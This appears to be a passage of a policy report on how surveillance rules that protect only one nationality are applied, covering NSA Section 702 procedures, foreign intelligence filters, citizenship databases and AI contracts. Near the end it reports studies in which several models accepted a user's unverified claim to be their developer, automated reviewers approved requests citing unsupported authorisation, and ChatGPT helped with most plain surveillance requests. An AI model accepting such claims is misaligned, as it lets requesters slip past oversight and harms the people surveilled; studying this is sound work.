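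The surveillance has continued despite the law's lapse. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a secret court that reviews the program's rules each year, had already approved it until 17 March 2027. In November, the director of national intelligence told Congress that the lapse had not caused a substantial decline in collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* Congress still had not renewed the law in early December, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) describes an unsettled argument over whether to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill.

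### How the NSA decides that a target is foreign

The fullest public account of the procedure is a 2014 report on Section 702 by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal watchdog. Some details may have changed since then.

The process begins with a lead about a particular person. Suppose an informant tells the NSA that a man in Karachi is buying missile parts and gives the agency the man's email address. An analyst can't start collecting his email based on the tip alone. She first has to make a "foreignness determination", which means checking several sources and judging from all the circumstances whether he is a non-US person outside the United States. This may take little new research if the agency has followed him for years, but a great deal if he is a stranger.

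The standard is reasonable belief. The government says this is not a "51% to 49% test", so the analyst can't go ahead just because the man seems slightly more likely to be foreign than American. If one source places him in Karachi and another in Chicago, she has to resolve the conflict first. She doesn't need probable cause, which police must show to get a warrant. The court reviews the procedures but not her decision about this man. Restore the Fourth, a group that campaigns against warrantless surveillance, objects in *Is FISA 702 A Domestic Surveillance Program* (2026) that Americans who hide their location with a virtual private network could be mistaken for foreigners abroad.

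The procedure requires more evidence about the man's location than about his citizenship. The analyst has to cite the documents that place him outside the United States and explain what they show. Under NSA policy, she also records that he is a non-US person, but she doesn't separately record why she thinks so. PCLOB found that analysts generally base this conclusion on the same information they use to determine location. Inferring nationality from location will give the right answer for most people in Karachi but the wrong one for the retired teacher in Lisbon, unless something else in her file connects her to Ohio.

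If the NSA knows nothing about a person's status, it applies a presumption. Its 2009 procedures, which The Guardian published in 2013, told analysts to presume that someone was a non-US person if that person was abroad or their location was unknown. Analysts dropped the presumption if they positively identified the person as American or if the communications gave them reason to believe so. The government has since revised the procedures, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* approved a newer set. The presumption is reasonable because nearly everyone outside the United States is foreign, but it misclassifies Americans abroad who have given no sign of their citizenship.

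The analyst must also name the foreign power or territory that she expects to learn about. Two senior analysts then check the whole request before the NSA sends the email address to a company such as the man's email provider. Officials from the Justice Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence review it afterwards. For some accounts, the FBI also checks its own records for signs that the NSA was wrong.

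Once messages from an account arrive, the analyst has to read at least a sample of them for signs that the user is American or has entered the United States. If the analyst finds any, the agency must promptly stop collecting from that account and from any others the person uses. In 2014, the NSA's systems reminded analysts to do this check within five business days of the first email and at least every 30 days after that.

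The NSA must also generally delete what it has collected, even if the original mistake was reasonable. One exception is that its director can keep a particular message that contains significant foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime, provided nobody has broken the procedures.

So the agency may get its best evidence about nationality only after surveillance has begun. If the man in Karachi mentions his American passport in the third week, the NSA has already collected three weeks of a US citizen's email. An AI model that first learned about the passport from his messages would also have already processed them.

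### What the error rates count

In 2013 the Justice Department reviewed a year of the NSA's targeting decisions to see how many were wrong. In 0.4% of them, the account had a user who was a US person or was in the United States on the day collection began. This low figure is the closest thing in the public record to an error rate for nationality.

The figure is probably an underestimate. The reviewers counted only cases in which the NSA later realised its mistake, usually because of something in the messages it had collected. If an American in Lisbon writes to Portuguese friends in Portuguese and never mentions a passport, the decision to treat them as a foreigner could count as correct indefinitely. The figure also combines mistakes about nationality with mistakes about location, such as targeting a Pakistani student who had just moved to Boston. Like a classifier's overall accuracy, it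 doesn't show what share of the Americans whom analysts considered were mistaken for foreigners.

Later reports instead give the rate at which agencies complied with their targeting procedures. PCLOB's 2023 report put this rate at at least 99.85% for the NSA and 99.99% for the FBI between December 2018 and May 2021. PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) extends the series to November 2024, with rates of at least 99.82% for the NSA and 99.96% for the FBI. It concludes that, overwhelmingly, the agencies are not targeting US persons "even inadvertently or mistakenly".

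These rates alone can't support that conclusion. Officials calculate them by dividing the number of incidents by the average number of accounts and phone numbers under surveillance. The incidents include late notifications and faulty paperwork, many of which have nothing to do with anyone's nationality. But an analyst who does her research properly and still mistakes an American for a foreigner has followed the procedures, so under the definitions in the 2014 report, her mistake triggers deletion but isn't a compliance incident.

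| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% of targeting decisions (2013 review) | Accounts that had a US person or someone in the US as a user when collection began | Mistakes that nobody noticed |
| At most 0.18 incidents per 100 accounts or numbers (NSA, 2021–2024) | Breaches of the targeting procedures, including paperwork errors | Reasonable determinations that turned out to be wrong |

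PCLOB was also weaker by the time of its 2026 report. It had only one member, the Republican Beth Williams, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). Its staff wrote the report, and a full board has not voted on it. The compliance figures come from joint reviews by the Justice Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, so the shortage of board members doesn't make them wrong, but it does mean that fewer people outside those agencies have examined them.

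Even a very good procedure makes a noticeable number of mistakes when it is applied to hundreds of thousands of targets. Fortune (2023) quotes the board's figure of about 246,073 targets for 2022, and the staff report puts the number for 2025 at about 349,823. As a rough illustration, if the 2013 error rate still held and applied to people as well as to targeting decisions, about 1,400 of the 2025 targets would have been Americans or people in the United States.

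The NSA also chooses the people it investigates, which makes determining their nationality easier for the agency than for the AI model. It has a lead on each one, and somebody has already decided that the person is worth several people's time. The analyst with a million phone records has no leads about any of the owners.

### Americans who write to foreigners

The error rates also leave out incidental collection. If a target in Karachi has a cousin in New Jersey who writes to him, the agency collects the emails she sends him, but this isn't counted as an error because she was never a target.

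The NSA can collect Americans' messages even when it identifies its targets' nationality correctly. If it made no errors among its 349,823 targets in 2025, and each target corresponded with one different American, the agency would hold messages from about 350,000 Americans. The real number could be much higher or lower. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* lists the lack of data on this incidental collection among the concerns that Congress heard before it renewed the law in 2024. Intelligence officials have long resisted requests for an estimate, partly because they say analysts would have to investigate the nationality of everyone who had written to a target.

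The staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board make a reasonable case that incidental collection is less intrusive than targeting. If an agency targets a man in Karachi who writes to his American cousin, it gets only her messages with him, not her messages to her doctor or friends. Three federal appeals courts have held that incidentally collecting messages like hers without a warrant is lawful.

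Bulk analysis by an AI system does not have that limit. If the cousin's phone is in the analyst's file, he has a month of records of her movements, regardless of whom she was visiting.

The FBI can later search part of this material for a particular American. It made 57,094 such searches in 2023 and 7,413 in 2025, a fall of about 87%. According to the staff report, 98.5% of the searches between April and November 2024 followed the rules. But these figures depend on what counts as a search. In March 2026 the surveillance court reportedly objected to filters that let analysts reach Americans' communications without the approvals and records that the law requires. It reportedly found that narrowing a set of results to one American's messages amounted to searching for that person.

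PCLOB's staff thought the privacy risks of the FBI's earlier filter were probably minimal, because it mostly showed messages that a broader search had already returned. It is hard to judge whether the staff were right because, according to IBTimes UK, the government had still not released the court's opinion in late October, six weeks after the legal deadline.

### Filters on internet cables

An agency that taps an internet cable needs an automatic filter, because its analysts can't research everyone whose messages pass through. Such a filter is much closer than individual research to what an AI provider would have to build.

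The NSA used filters based on internet addresses when it collected messages that merely mentioned a target's email address. If someone in Chicago mentioned a target in Karachi in an email to a friend in Miami, the filter was supposed to discard the message because both internet addresses were in the United States. It could fail if the email travelled through a foreign server. The government conceded that up to 0.197% of the single messages it acquired from internet cables could be wholly domestic. The surveillance court estimated in 2011 that this could mean tens of thousands of Americans' domestic messages a year.

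Messages that travelled in bundles, such as the emails a server may send together when a user opens an inbox, were harder to sort. The court estimated that each year the NSA acquired between 97,000 and 140,000 bundles without being able to tell whether the user was in the United States. PCLOB thought that even a perfect filter would be out of date as soon as an internet service changed its software. In 2017 the NSA stopped collecting messages that only mention a target, and Congress has since banned the practice.

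Those filters checked only location. Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, must remove the communications of people in Germany and of German citizens abroad. Its filter checks for signs such as the +49 telephone prefix, German internet addresses and .de domain names. It also uses a list of foreign numbers and accounts known to belong to Germans. If a German moved to Lisbon and bought a Portuguese phone, the filter would miss her messages unless her new number was on the list. Analysts would then have to notice that she is German and delete them.

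The BND has defended the filter as effective, but Germany's data protection commissioner inspected the service's listening station at Bad Aibling in Bavaria and concluded that the filter had systemic defects and let protected communications through. Her assessment leaked in 2016. A percentage would not settle the disagreement, because the volume of traffic is so large that even a low error rate could let many protected communications through. If a filter processed a hundred million German communications and missed one in a thousand, 100,000 would get through.

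Germany's Constitutional Court ruled on the system on 19 May 2020 (1 BvR 2835/17). The complainants were mostly foreign journalists, whom the filter was not designed to protect. The court held that the German state must respect the privacy of telecommunications and the freedom of the press even when it surveils foreigners abroad. It found the existing law unconstitutional and gave parliament until the end of 2021 to replace it. The ruling still allowed the service to search foreign communications in bulk, under tighter limits and independent oversight.

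The judges accepted that the service might have to capture mixed traffic before it could filter out the German part. But they said the law had to require the service to use the available filtering technology and keep it up to date. Analysts who later found German communications that the filter had missed generally had to delete them at once.

The judgment also makes the filter's mistakes less serious. Before it, a German whom the filter missed was treated like a foreigner, and the government maintained that this part of the constitution didn't protect foreigners abroad. A German the filter misses is still treated like a foreigner, but foreigners abroad now have constitutional rights too, although the rules protecting them are looser. A company could design an AI rule the same way, keeping the strictest limits on targeting its own country's people and giving everyone else some protection that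 doesn't depend on nationality.

Switzerland's rule depends only on location. Its intelligence service may search internet traffic on cables that cross the border, but it may not use communications whose sender and recipient are both in Switzerland. Traffic between two people in Zurich can still leave the country and return, so the service has to filter it out. In November 2025, the Federal Administrative Court held that the system violated the Swiss constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights. It found that the law did not do enough to ensure that the service processed only relevant and accurate data, or to protect journalists' sources and lawyers' communications. The court let the surveillance continue for up to five years while parliament amends the law.

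Both courts asked for oversight and for limits on what the service does with the messages that remain after filtering, so a better filter alone would not satisfy either.

### Kim Dotcom's visa

New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB), intercepted the communications of Kim Dotcom, the German-born founder of the file-sharing site Megaupload. The law forbade the agency to intercept the communications of New Zealand citizens and permanent residents, and Dotcom had held a residence visa since 2010. The United States wanted to prosecute him for copyright offences. Late in 2011, the New Zealand police, who knew who he was and where he lived, asked the GCSB to help them prepare a raid on his house near Auckland.

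An official inquiry in 2012 traced the error to a misunderstanding of Dotcom's visa. An earlier change to immigration law had extended legal protection to people with his kind of visa, but officials thought he had to complete further steps in the immigration process before the law protected him. The prime minister, John Key, apologised to him that September.

Few determinations of nationality are easier than this one. The agency had one named target, Dotcom, and another part of the same government had issued his visa, but the agency's officials still misread the definition. An AI model with access to Dotcom's immigration file could have made the same mistake, particularly if its training data described the law as it stood before the change.

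After the scandal, Rebecca Kitteridge, a senior civil servant, reviewed the GCSB's compliance with the law. Her report, which became public in April 2013, raised doubts about whether the GCSB had acted legally when it helped the police and the domestic security service in cases involving 88 New Zealanders. Most of these cases seem to have resulted from the GCSB's reading of the law rather than from mistakes about nationality. The GCSB believed that when it helped another agency with a lawful operation, it could rely on that agency's powers, so the ban on spying on New Zealanders did not apply. The official who oversaw the intelligence services later found the law unclear and did not conclude that the GCSB had broken it.

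The 88 cases show that a nationality-limited rule can fail even when everyone knows the target's nationality, if the agency finds a reason to think the rule doesn't apply. They are therefore poor evidence that agencies can't tell who is protected.

### Citizenship records and face matching

The US government has no complete register of its citizens. Immigration agencies should have the best evidence of nationality, because some of them decide who becomes a permanent resident or a citizen, but most Americans are citizens by birth, and their birth certificates are in state and local archives. The federal government has passport files for passport applicants, naturalisation files for immigrants, and Social Security records for nearly everyone, but these were not designed as a single list.

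The Department of Homeland Security tries to verify citizenship and immigration status with SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements). Government offices long used it mainly to check whether immigrants qualified for benefits, one case at a time. In 2025 the department connected it to Social Security records and let states upload whole voter rolls to look for non-citizens.

Social Security records are a weak source for determining nationality because they often show a person's citizenship status on the day she applied for her number. If an engineer from Pune becomes a citizen ten years later and doesn't tell the Social Security Administration, its records may still list her as a foreigner.

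Texas ran its voter roll of more than 18 million people through the new system and announced in October 2025 that it had found 2,724 "potential noncitizens". County officials then began checking the names. In Travis County, which includes Austin, about a quarter of the people flagged had already shown the state proof of citizenship when they applied for a driving licence or identity card. Homeland Security also had to correct results it had sent to several other states.

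The 2,724 names are only about 0.015% of the Texas roll, so even if every one were wrong, the system would have misclassified very few voters. But a Texan who receives a letter questioning her citizenship is one of those 2,724, and among them the chance of a mistake is much higher. Most of the errors affect naturalised citizens, whose status has changed since it was first recorded. If an AI provider used SAVE to enforce a nationality-limited rule, these would be the protected people it would be most likely to miss.

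Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers now also check people's status with a phone app called Mobile Fortify, which compares a photograph of someone's face with government photographs and returns a name and immigration details. In 2025, Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE had told the committee that it treated a match as a "definitive" determination of someone's status. He said officers could disregard evidence of citizenship such as a birth certificate.

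A case in Oregon shows why it is unwise to rely on ICE's facial recognition app to determine nationality. An officer scanned the same detained woman twice, and the app returned two different names, so at least one was wrong. One case can't establish an error rate, and ICE has not published one for the conditions in which its officers use the app, such as bad light or a face half turned away. A false match could attach a stranger's immigration record to a citizen. Even a correct match can indicate the wrong nationality if the record is inaccurate or predates the person's naturalisation.

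ICE made such mistakes before it had the app, even though it could question people in person. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2021 that between October 2014 and March 2020, ICE had arrested 674 people whom its own data identified as potential US citizens, and had deported 70. The auditors also found that ICE didn't systematically track its encounters with people who might be citizens.

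### Homeland Security's "mixed systems"

The Privacy Act of 1974 gives only citizens and permanent residents the right to see many of the records that federal agencies keep about them and to ask for corrections. This restriction is hard to apply in a department whose databases also contain millions of people who are neither. A single file of airline passengers may include citizens, permanent residents and other foreigners. The department may not know everyone's current status, and some passengers will become permanent residents or citizens while it still has the file.

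In 2007, Homeland Security adopted a policy for "mixed systems", databases that hold personal information about both people the Privacy Act covers and people it doesn't. The department would treat all of the information as though the Act applied. White House budget officials had encouraged agencies to do this as early as 1975. A foreign visitor could ask to see and correct her record, although the policy couldn't give her the Act's right to sue. The department didn't have to establish a person's nationality before deciding how to handle her data, and a citizen it had wrongly recorded as a foreigner kept her rights.

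The mixed-systems policy also had drawbacks. Staff had to answer requests from people Congress had not given those rights, and supporters of a nationality-limited rule could fairly object that the department had extended a statute beyond the people it was written for. In January 2017, President Trump ordered agencies to exclude everyone except citizens and permanent residents from their Privacy Act protections, as far as the law allowed. (President Biden revoked the order in 2021.) Homeland Security replaced the mixed-systems policy in April 2017. The new policy kept some general privacy principles for everybody's records but reserved the Act's rights for people covered by the Act or another law. A citizen whom the department had listed as a foreigner might then have to prove her citizenship before she could use the Act to correct the mistake.

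## What happens when the requester misstates the target's nationality

Most errors in government databases are accidents, but a person requesting an AI system's help may have a reason to misstate the target's nationality. Suppose the analyst now has a list of scrambled email addresses and the times of the messages between them, and he asks a model to work out which addresses belong to the same people. Asked whether any of them are Americans, he types that they are all foreign, and the model has nothing to check this against.

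### A statement that costs nothing

Suppose a provider receives 100 requests like this a month, and 30 of the lists consist mostly of Americans. If answering "foreign" gets the work done and has no downside, everyone who wants the work done will give that answer. Economists call such an answer cheap talk. It leaves the chance that a given list is mostly American at 30%, the same as before the model asked.

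Some people dislike lying even when it is free, so in practice the answer carries a little information. Let $\ell$ be the share of requesters with American lists who lie about them, and assume that requesters with foreign lists tell the truth. Among the lists described as foreign, the share that are really American is

$$\frac{0.3\,\ell}{0.3\,\ell + 0.7}.$$

This is 30% if all of those requesters lie and about 8% if only one in five does. So asking helps somewhat, mainly by stopping honest analysts who hadn't thought about the question. But the rule exists largely to restrain agencies that want to do what it forbids, and a provider that can't see an agency's work can't estimate how often its staff would lie.

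A check can make the statement more informative. Suppose a false statement is worth 10 to the agency, in whatever units, and that getting caught costs it 200. If the chance of detection is $p$, the expected penalty is $200p$, and lying stops paying when

$$200p > 10, \quad\text{or}\quad p > 5\%.$$

This assumes that the agency keeps the results even if it gets caught. If it also loses them, the threshold falls only slightly, to $10/210$, or about 4.8%. The size of the penalty matters much more. If the agency keeps the results, a penalty of 20 would deter lying only if the chance of detection exceeded 50%, and with a penalty of 5, the agency would gain by lying even if it were certain to be caught.

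The gain is hard to estimate and can vary enormously. An official who believes that a list might reveal a bomb plot may value the answer at 1,000, and then no audit backed by a penalty of 200 will deter him. The rule is therefore weakest when officials most want to break it. (Some people would say that in such a case they should break it. A rule can allow for that openly, with an emergency exception that somebody reviews afterwards, and then nobody needs to lie.)

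The penalty also has to fall on whoever decides to lie. If a supervisor wants the results and a junior analyst types the false statement, disciplining the analyst may not change what the supervisor requests next.

### Who can penalise a government customer

A provider can close a marketing firm's account if the firm lies to it. OpenAI says it could similarly terminate its agreement with the Pentagon, "as with any contract", if the Pentagon violated the terms.

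Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, doubts that this is much of a threat. Under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier in a dispute with the government typically has to keep performing and seek relief later, usually in the form of money. OpenAI's contract may not be an ordinary one. In 2025 the Pentagon bought AI from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI through "other transactions", agreements worth up to $200 million each that fall outside the main federal procurement rules. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) explains that the parties to such an agreement negotiate its terms themselves. OpenAI hasn't said whether its classified deal takes this form. It may have won a strong right to terminate, but outsiders can't tell because the provisions on notice, time to correct a breach and disputes are not public.

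The published clauses give OpenAI one legal advantage it would otherwise lack, even where they only repeat what the law already requires. A company generally can't sue because the government has violated strangers' Fourth Amendment rights, but it can claim that the same conduct breached its own contract.

Even a strong right to terminate is a weak penalty for lying about nationality. The surveillance has already happened by the time the provider ends the contract. The government might also refuse to stop using the system. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that military commanders had become so dependent on Claude that, if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use its powers to keep the technology until it had a replacement. And if a replacement is easy to find, the agency loses little when the contract ends. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that he expected at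 least one competitor, probably xAI, to do whatever the government wanted.

A provider also has reasons not to act on the false statements it notices. Ending the contract would cost it revenue, and it might owe damages if a court later found no breach. The supply chain designation that followed Anthropic's refusal also gives any company a reason not to accuse the Pentagon of lying. Suppose a provider notices 20% of false statements but acts on only one in ten of those. The agency then faces a 2% chance of a penalty, well below the 5% needed.

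The government sometimes punishes its own officials. In 2017 the FBI was renewing its surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to the Trump campaign, when Kevin Clinesmith, an FBI lawyer, altered an email to say that Page had not been a source for another agency. The Justice Department's inspector general found the change, and Clinesmith pleaded guilty in 2020 to making a false statement. A judge sentenced him to a year's probation.

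That case shows what makes a lie about a target detectable, although it did not concern nationality. The false statement was in a document that a named person controlled, and an investigator could compare it with the original email. The case also drew wide attention in Washington, which most surveillance requests never get. An analyst who types "all foreign" into a chat window leaves much less evidence, and an investigator can check the claim only if somebody has kept the list and the conversation.

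### Mistakes and missing columns

Punishing lies does not stop people from making false statements they believe. Suppose three analysts upload the same list and tell the model that they know of no Americans on it. Ana is lying. Ben is repeating what the broker wrongly told him. Carla is telling the truth, because a colleague deleted the country column before giving her the file. The model cannot tell these cases apart because it receives the same input in each.

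A penalty might make Ben check more carefully, but a penalty for being wrong would also punish analysts who have done nothing careless. The Frankfurt file of 330 phones had about a 96% chance of including at least one American. If an analyst had to state that it included none, and an auditor caught 5% of false statements, his expected penalty would be

$$0.96 \times 0.05 \times 200 = 9.6.$$

That is nearly the whole gain of 10 for an analyst who has acted in good faith. He would also have a strong reason not to report any American he later found in the results.

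It would be better to penalise concealment. An analyst who discovers a mistake and reports it would have to delete the results but face no other consequence, much as the NSA must generally delete what it collected through a reasonable error. The provider could then reserve the penalty of 200 for people who knew and said nothing. Analysts would lose little by reporting honestly, but investigators would find it difficult to prove what somebody knew.

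Carla's colleague may have had a good reason to delete the nationality column, since removing sensitive fields is normal privacy practice and a list without nationalities is less useful for immigration enforcement. But the deletion also removed the fact on which the rule depends, before Carla made any statement. A penalty for lying can't apply to her, and it can't apply to her colleague either unless the rule requires him to keep the information.

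Data can omit people's names and still show whether a rule protects them. American intelligence reports often replace an American's name with a label such as "U.S. person 1", and a reader who wants the name has to request it. A custodian (the office or company that holds the data) could similarly prepare a list for an AI system, replacing each name with a random code and marking each person as protected, unprotected or unknown. The model could then apply a nationality-limited rule without access to anyone's identity, but it would still depend entirely on whoever filled in the labels.

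### Models that accept unsupported claims

The model might at least show some resistance to the analyst's claim. In a test at Purdue University, Abbas and Xu (2026) found mixed results in how models handle claims they can't verify. Their September paper, *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, reports that all five models tested (ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen3.7-Plus, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Llama 3.2) rejected a user's bare claim to be one of their developers.

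The researchers then asked the models to write their own test to verify the claim. Claude declined, saying it had no reliable way to check the answers. ChatGPT wrote questions but said that good answers would show only knowledge, not identity. Qwen, Mistral and Llama each wrote a test, graded the user's answers and accepted him as a developer, although the conversation contained no employee record or login.

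Accepting the claim may have made little practical difference. When the researchers asked Qwen and Mistral whether the user's new status changed what he could access, both answered that it did not. Those answers are untested, because the researchers didn't connect any tools or try to use the supposed status to obtain anything. Llama claimed to see hidden details of the system it was running on but still refused to reveal passwords and server names.

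The test used only five models and one scripted sequence, and it concerned the requester's identity. A target's nationality is harder for a model to establish by asking questions, because the target isn't in the conversation. The analyst's confident and detailed answers about the people on his list would show, at most, that he knows a lot about them. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) found more generally that unsupported claims of authorisation make automated reviewers more likely to approve a request.

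Abbas and Xu conclude that identity has to come from a component outside the model, and that nothing written in the conversation should be able to create or change it. They suggest storing each role with its issuer, a level of assurance and an expiry date. The same format would work for a target's nationality. An entry for the engineer in Columbus might record that she is a non-US person, that the agency took this from visa records and is fairly sure of it, and that the agency has to check again in six months. The expiry date matters because she could get her green card in the meantime.

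### Allies who exchange results

A rule that protects only one nationality can also fail when requesters state the target's nationality truthfully. Suppose an American agency and a British one each use an AI system under a contract that protects only their own country's people. The British agency studies Americans, the American agency studies Britons, and they exchange the results. Both agencies correctly describe their targets as foreign but still obtain analyses of their own populations.

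People have long suspected intelligence services of doing this. Drawing on an earlier book, Müller (2009), in *Would You Mind Being Watched by Machines?*, raised the possibility that the states behind Echelon, a surveillance network run by the United States and close allies, might exchange information about each other's nationals to avoid responsibility for spying on their own. He argued that such an arrangement would be stable because a state's laws typically don't stop it from spying on foreigners, and their own state is unlikely to complain when it has no evidence and may be doing the same.

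In the clearest documented case, Canadian Federal Court judge Richard Mosley issued a warrant in 2009 that let the Canadian Security Intelligence Service intercept, from inside Canada, the communications of two Canadians who were abroad. The service then asked allied agencies, to which the two were simply foreigners, to help monitor them. It had not told the court, which was supposed to protect the two Canadians, that it would do this. In 2013 Mosley found that the service had breached its duty of candour and that the warrant did not authorise the allies' involvement. An appeal court agreed the following year.

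The evidence about Britain and the United States is less complete. In November 2013, The Guardian and Channel 4 News published documents from Edward Snowden showing that Britain had agreed in 2007 to let the NSA keep and analyse certain data it had incidentally collected about British people, including mobile numbers and email addresses. The documents don't show that the NSA sent its analysis back so that British agencies could avoid British law. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee had investigated a similar allegation in the summer of 2013 and rejected it. It found that in the cases it reviewed, whenever GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had asked the Americans for information, a minister had already signed an interception warrant.

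Several countries limit such exchanges. Executive Order 12333 forbids American intelligence agencies from asking others to do what the order forbids the agencies to do. British officials generally need a warrant before they ask a foreign authority to intercept the messages of someone they believe to be in Britain. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 2020 that intelligence exchanges must not be used to get around domestic legal limits.

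The American and British rules cover requests, so they don't stop an ally from volunteering what it has found. Rules on handling the material can apply once it arrives, but outsiders may struggle to find out what they are. In February 2015 the tribunal that hears complaints against Britain's intelligence services held that the arrangements for receiving American intercepts had been unlawful until the previous December, because the government had kept the safeguards secret. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights accepted Britain's rules on receiving foreign intercepts, but said that states may not use requests for such material to escape their own obligations.

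AI contracts could have the same gap. The clauses OpenAI has published protect US persons when the Department of War uses the system. They don't cover a foreign government's use of a similar system, or what the Department might do with the results of that use. If the Department asked the model to analyse an ally's report on people in Ohio, the clause on deliberate monitoring might apply. Under Benjamin Wittes's proposal, which bans only the acquisition of data, the model could probably help, at least if the ally had volunteered the report.

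A provider that sells to several allies could close much of this gap by protecting all of their people in every contract. For the Five Eyes, the alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, that would cover nearly half a billion people. None of the five governments could then use the provider's system to study another's population in bulk, so they would have much less to exchange. But all five would have to agree to the restriction, and somebody would have to determine whether each target belonged to any of five groups, each with its own legal definition. The allies could also do the work with another company's model.

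### What each remedy proves

No remedy gives the model direct knowledge of the target's nationality. Remedies differ in who supplies that information and how hard it is to falsify undetected.

| Remedy | Who holds the fact | What it proves | What a dishonest custodian could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presuming protection when status is unknown | Nobody | Nothing about the target | Record the status as known and foreign |
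| Signed attestation by the data's custodian | The agency or broker that holds the data | Who made the statement, and about which file | Sign a false statement |
| Cryptographic credential | The authority that issued it, such as a passport office | That the issuer vouched for the fact and nobody has altered it | Link a genuine credential to the wrong person's data |
| Logs open to an outside auditor | The agency, and sometimes the provider | What the system recorded | Do the work where nothing records it |

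Presuming that people of unknown status are protected would deny the agency most of the Frankfurt file, but it would also require somebody to state that the people are foreign before the model helps. Even if that statement is false, an investigator can test it and question whoever made it. Under the opposite presumption, which the NSA's older procedures used for people abroad, Carla's file goes through without any such statement because the people's status is unknown.

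An attestation is a statement of fact that an accountable party signs and that somebody can check later. It makes a person who lies about the target's nationality easier to identify. The data's custodian is usually the best party to sign, because the custodian knows which broker sold the data and what the agency has done to it since, while the analyst may know only what a colleague told him. One dishonest person is still enough for abuse, but that person must have signed a claim about a particular file.

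A digital signature can't make a claim about the target's nationality true. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*, prove this for diaries and other personal archives, and the argument also applies to phone records. The same keys and signed bytes could exist in two worlds, one where the statement is true and one where it is false. A program that checks only the signature gets identical input in both, so it can't be guaranteed to answer correctly in both.

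Their work also suggests what an attestation should contain. They label each record by type, so that observations and quotations don't get confused, and trace every derived record to its original source. Suppose a broker says that its data comes from Europe, the agency's data office repeats this in a form, and the analyst repeats the form to the model. All three statements come from one source. An honest attestation would read, "The broker told us on 3 March that the records come from European apps, and we removed every point inside the United States." The custodian knows both of those things, but it can't know that all 330 owners are foreign, and a form that required it to say so would produce many false signatures. Conduct-based rules also depend on some facts that the model can't verify, such as whether a court order exists, and a custodian could attest to those in the same way.

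Cryptographic credentials provide stronger evidence because the statement comes from an authority that knows the fact first-hand. For example, the state that issues a modern passport signs the holder's details on the chip, including their nationality, and a border gate can check the signature. A person could in principle use a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement without revealing anything else, to show that she is American without giving her name.

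The target's passport would show her nationality, but she has it, and she doesn't know that anyone is analysing her phone. To check without asking her, the agency would need a register linking every phone to its owner's citizenship, and building one would be a much larger intrusion than the analysis the rule was meant to control. Even then, an American who had never registered would look the same as a foreigner.

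Credentials are better suited to proving that somebody approved a request. In *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026) describe a proof that ties together who is asking, the exact action, the circumstances and the version of the policy that applies. They built a prototype of part of it. An agency could use such a proof to show that its general counsel had approved one search of one file. But the proof shows only that the facts fed into it satisfy the policy, so if the custodian has entered a false nationality, a valid proof can still lead to the wrong conclusion. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández also stress that evidence of identity, of authorisation and of what the system then did are separate, and they leave open how to guarantee that the system carries out the action it approved.

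Logs are the remedy that can supply the chance of detection in the incentive calculation. Suppose an agency uploads 2,000 files a year and an outside auditor examines 200 of them, recognising a false statement half the time. The chance of catching any one lie is then 5%. With a gain of 10 from lying and a penalty of 200 if caught, the expected penalty only equals the gain. To make lying a losing choice, the auditor would have to examine more files or recognise lies more often, or the penalty would have to be higher.

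The auditor also needs to trust that the log is complete. Cryptography can show that nobody has altered or removed earlier entries, but, as Alpay and Alpay point out, it can't show that every event was recorded. If the provider kept a second log, the auditor could compare the two. OpenAI's cloud deployment might make this possible. Anthropic has no access to the government's prompts in Claude Gov, so it couldn't keep such a log.

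It is also unclear who would have the right to check for misstatements. Tillipman argues that the government's fast, commercial way of buying AI makes it hard for agencies to secure audit rights over their suppliers. Here, someone would need to audit the agency, and the clauses OpenAI has published don't give any outsider that right. The full contract might, but TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* notes that OpenAI hasn't released it.

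An auditor with full access would still have to find out whether the targets were Americans, but could do this for a sample. If the analyst had described a file of Ohio families as foreign, checking a handful of the 330 owners would expose him. If the file came from Frankfurt and included three Americans, a random sample of 20 owners would contain at least one of them only about 17% of the time:

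$$1 - \frac{310 \times 309 \times 308}{330 \times 329 \times 328} \approx 0.17.$$

An audit can therefore catch the lies that put the most Americans under surveillance, but it often misses the few Americans in a file made up mostly of foreigners. It also requires the auditor to identify 20 people who may have done nothing to attract a government's attention, though not the other 310.

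## Whether conduct is easier to recognise than nationality

An auditor can usually check a conduct-based rule by reading the request, without finding out who the people in the file are. A model should be able to do the same, and researchers have begun to test this by asking models for help with surveillance and counting how often they give it.

### Plain requests for surveillance help

In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain (2026) of Simon Fraser University in Canada tested the public version of ChatGPT between March and May 2026. The requests covered seven categories: physical infrastructure such as camera networks, targeting of individuals, surveillance code, disinformation and censorship, inference of private facts, automated monitoring, and systems that combine several of these. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 (60%) of the 55 requests that stated the task in plain language.

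A person read every response. A response counted as help if it gave usable content, such as working code or a system design, even if it also included a warning. ChatGPT raised a legal, regulatory or ethical concern in 24 of the 55 responses and suggested a lawful or more private alternative in 25.

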